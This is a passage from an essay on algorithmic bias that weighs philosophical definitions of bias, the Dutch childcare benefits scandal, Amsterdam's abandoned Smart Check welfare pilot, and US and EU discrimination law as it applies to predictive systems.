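Green's argument also assumes that a court or a bank is answerable for an inequality it didn't create. Philosophers call an injustice structural when it results from many rules and actions combined. Iris Marion Young described a single mother who becomes homeless through a series of ordinary market transactions, none of them wrong in itself. Demanding accounts of responsibility hold that an institution whose decisions reproduce such an injustice shares responsibility for correcting it. On these accounts, the lender whose accurate model turned away twice as many reliable applicants from a historically excluded group would have to change something, even though it didn't draw the redlining maps.

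*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* objects that this charge rests on moral views that reasonable people reject. The objection starts from what the word "biased" does. When a regulator or campaigner calls an algorithm biased, the word carries a demand that somebody fix it or stop using it. People who try to exercise power over others in this way, the argument goes, should make only demands that nobody could reasonably reject. Otherwise they push others around instead of reasoning with them. (The rule doesn't cover a seminar, or a company that decides its own product is too biased to sell.)

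The paper uses a strict standard for reasonable disagreement: both people must be rational, have equally good evidence and adequate moral motives, and still disagree after reasoning without mistakes. It argues that disputes over economic justice can meet this standard. Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. Others care most about the worst-off, about whether everyone has enough, or about whether people acquired what they have without force or fraud. Common definitions of algorithmic bias implicitly rest on the egalitarian view.

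The paper also denies that contributing to an injustice is always wrong. A family that sells its house because racist buyers are driving prices down may add to segregation, but it is hard to say the family must stay and lose its savings.

It therefore proposes that an algorithm is biased against a group only if three conditions hold:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- its use violates distributive justice even by the most permissive reasonable standard;
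- nobody can reasonably deny that the violation involves its users failing in their responsibilities.

Suppose that trained staff at an eye clinic detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. An algorithm would detect 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Of 1,000 cases in the first group, it would miss 30, while staff would miss 100. The algorithm would introduce an inequality between the groups, but everyone would be better off than with staff, so it is not biased under the definition. If it detected only 89% of cases in the first group, it would be biased under the definition, because it would fall below the standard of care that doctors owe each patient.

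Those verdicts are sensible. In a harder version of the case, discrimination at work keeps members of the first group from attending screening, so they make up only 7.3% of referrals. The algorithm would lower this to 7.1%, because it helps the others slightly more. The paper argues that a diagnostic tool isn't responsible for fixing the labour market, and that a clinic that refused the algorithm would leave 70 more patients in every 1,000 undetected to keep the first group's share of referrals 0.2 percentage points higher.

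The definition does worse with the firm that never promoted mothers who worked part-time. The model trained on the firm's records was right about every employee, so it was no less accurate for these mothers and the first condition is not met. Yet the paper condemns direct discrimination and argues that even libertarians should. Measuring accuracy against ability instead of promotion would solve this problem, but choosing that target is a moral judgement, which the first condition was supposed to avoid.

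The burden of justification also falls on only one side. A campaigner who demands that a bank change its algorithm must show that nobody could reasonably reject the demand, while the bank can keep refusing loans without meeting a similar test. This may be defensible for a private lender, but it is much less so for a public authority, which also makes demands of people and can seize their wages if they don't comply. If power over others requires a justification that they could accept, a state that uses a model against its citizens owes them that justification.

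### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can get a benefit that pays part of their childcare costs. In the 2010s the tax authority, which paid the benefit, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It used a model to pick out risky applications for staff to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Most of the harm came from what officials did next. They stopped payments and demanded the benefit back, often for whole years, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused many of them a normal repayment plan on the grounds that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer. For years, the highest administrative court upheld the rule that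 a small fault could cost a family the entire benefit.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice. The prime minister and the entire cabinet resigned the following month, as Narayanan recounts. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for discriminatory use of nationality data.

Narayanan cites the scandal as an example of absent appeals, and the facts largely support this. If the tax authority had removed nationality from its model and flagged every group at the same rate, fewer immigrants would have suffered, but more Dutch citizens might have, and they would have faced the same debts with no effective way to object. The harsh repayment rule came from legislation and from how officials and judges read it, so changing the model would not have removed it. Many cases began without the model, when investigators suspected a childcare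 agency and stopped the benefits of all its customers.

Yet the disparity was also wrong in itself. A parent's citizenship is no evidence of whether she filled in a form honestly, and a state that treats foreigners as suspects insults them even if it later clears them. Evidence of discrimination also helped turn what had looked like a series of private debts into a public scandal. The tax authority denied parents both the working appeal and the equal treatment they needed.

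This case is unjust by both the demanding philosophical test and the permissive one. An egalitarian would object to the burden on immigrant families, and a libertarian would object that the state took money from people who had done nothing to forfeit it. Nobody could reasonably deny that officials had failed in their duties.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), a newspaper account published by Rainforest Journalism Fund, describes an experiment that Amsterdam began in 2021 to show that a city could use AI to detect welfare fraud ethically and effectively. The model, Smart Check, helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate before the city paid anything. According to the account, the city wanted no secrecy and aimed to protect vulnerable citizens rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible.

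The city addressed many of the standard's questions while preparing Smart Check. The system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights, and an ethical review. The city also consulted a council that represents people on welfare, which opposed the project.

When tests showed biased results, the city reweighted the training records and tried the revised model on real applications in 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. The register lists its end date as September 2023.

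One likely reason the correction did not hold is that the model had learned from past investigations. The city knew the outcome only for people its staff had chosen to investigate, and new applicants may have differed from them. Reweighting could even out the error rates in those records without doing the same for people who weren't in them. A fair result on old data is therefore weak evidence that a system will be fair in use.

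In *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) use Smart Check's failure to ask whether such programs can ever be fair. They contrast two answers in an extract published by Rainforest Journalism Fund. De Koning, who worked on the project, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. De Zwart, a critic, thought it posed a risk to claimants' rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

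The Amsterdam pilot is evidence that good intentions and careful design are not enough. A single pilot can't prove that a fair system is impossible, since a better label or more varied records might have produced a better model. The pilot also shows the value of being ready to stop. Amsterdam found the fault in a limited trial and dropped the system, whereas the tax authority continued for years after parents began to complain.

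Dropping the model didn't make the city's decisions fair. Caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and the model learned from their past choices. The city would need to test their decisions for the same gaps. De Zwart's objection also applies to these decisions to some extent, because a person who needs money for food can't easily refuse an investigation, whoever orders it.

### What discrimination law treats as wrong

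American courts recognise two main kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* describes disparate treatment as intentionally disadvantaging a protected group, and disparate impact as using a neutral-looking practice that has a discriminatory effect. Green links disparate treatment to formal equality and disparate impact, in part, to substantive equality.

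The first category is hard to apply to software because software has no intentions. An employer that tells its program to reject women is plainly liable, but one whose program learned a pattern from old CVs may not have meant to exclude anyone. Disparate impact covers this second case. In employment, the applicant first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

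This sequence is closer to the public-interest standard than to a fairness definition, because a gap between groups starts the argument but doesn't settle it. Whether the tool works also matters, since an employer can hardly call a program necessary if it predicts nothing. But a program that also predicts nothing and rejects all groups at the same rate breaks neither rule.

The two rules can also conflict. If a court set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants to equalise false positive rates, it would reduce a disparate impact by treating people differently because of race. Green notes that this would often be unlawful.

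In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote them into statute in 1991. But few applicants have the money or the data to sue alone, and hidden patterns are harder to find without government investigators.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how disparate-impact claims apply to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims continue, ruling that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent even though it supplies the software and the employers do the hiring. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over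 to join the age claim. Workday denies discriminating, and the rulings settled only who may sue and on what grounds. They still matter to the dispute between Narayanan and his critics, because a claim about a statistical pattern has given rejected applicants a way to obtain a vendor's records, which they could not have done by appealing to a single employer.

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, though direct discrimination doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's equality directives cover characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, but not poverty. A system that concentrates on poor neighbourhoods may therefore fall outside these directives unless it also burdens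 a protected group. The successful legal challenge to SyRI was based on privacy.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has suffered harm. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and in decisions about public benefits. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, which addresses representation bias. It must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, which addresses population bias. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, which could expose measurement bias if someone reads the statement critically.

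Historical bias is harder to address through Article 10, because the records may be accurate, relevant and representative. A developer has to recognise that an accurate pattern could still lead to discrimination, and the law does not specify how much of the pattern to remove. Better data also could not have given Dutch parents an appeal. Other provisions of the Act, including a right to an explanation of some decisions, partly address that problem. Narayanan calls the Act's approach to accountability comprehensive but warns that it could end in "compliance theater".

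The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the reported new date for uses such as hiring and public benefits is December 2027. Until the rules take effect, people who are denied a job or benefit through such a system have to rely mainly on Europe's existing discrimination and data protection laws.
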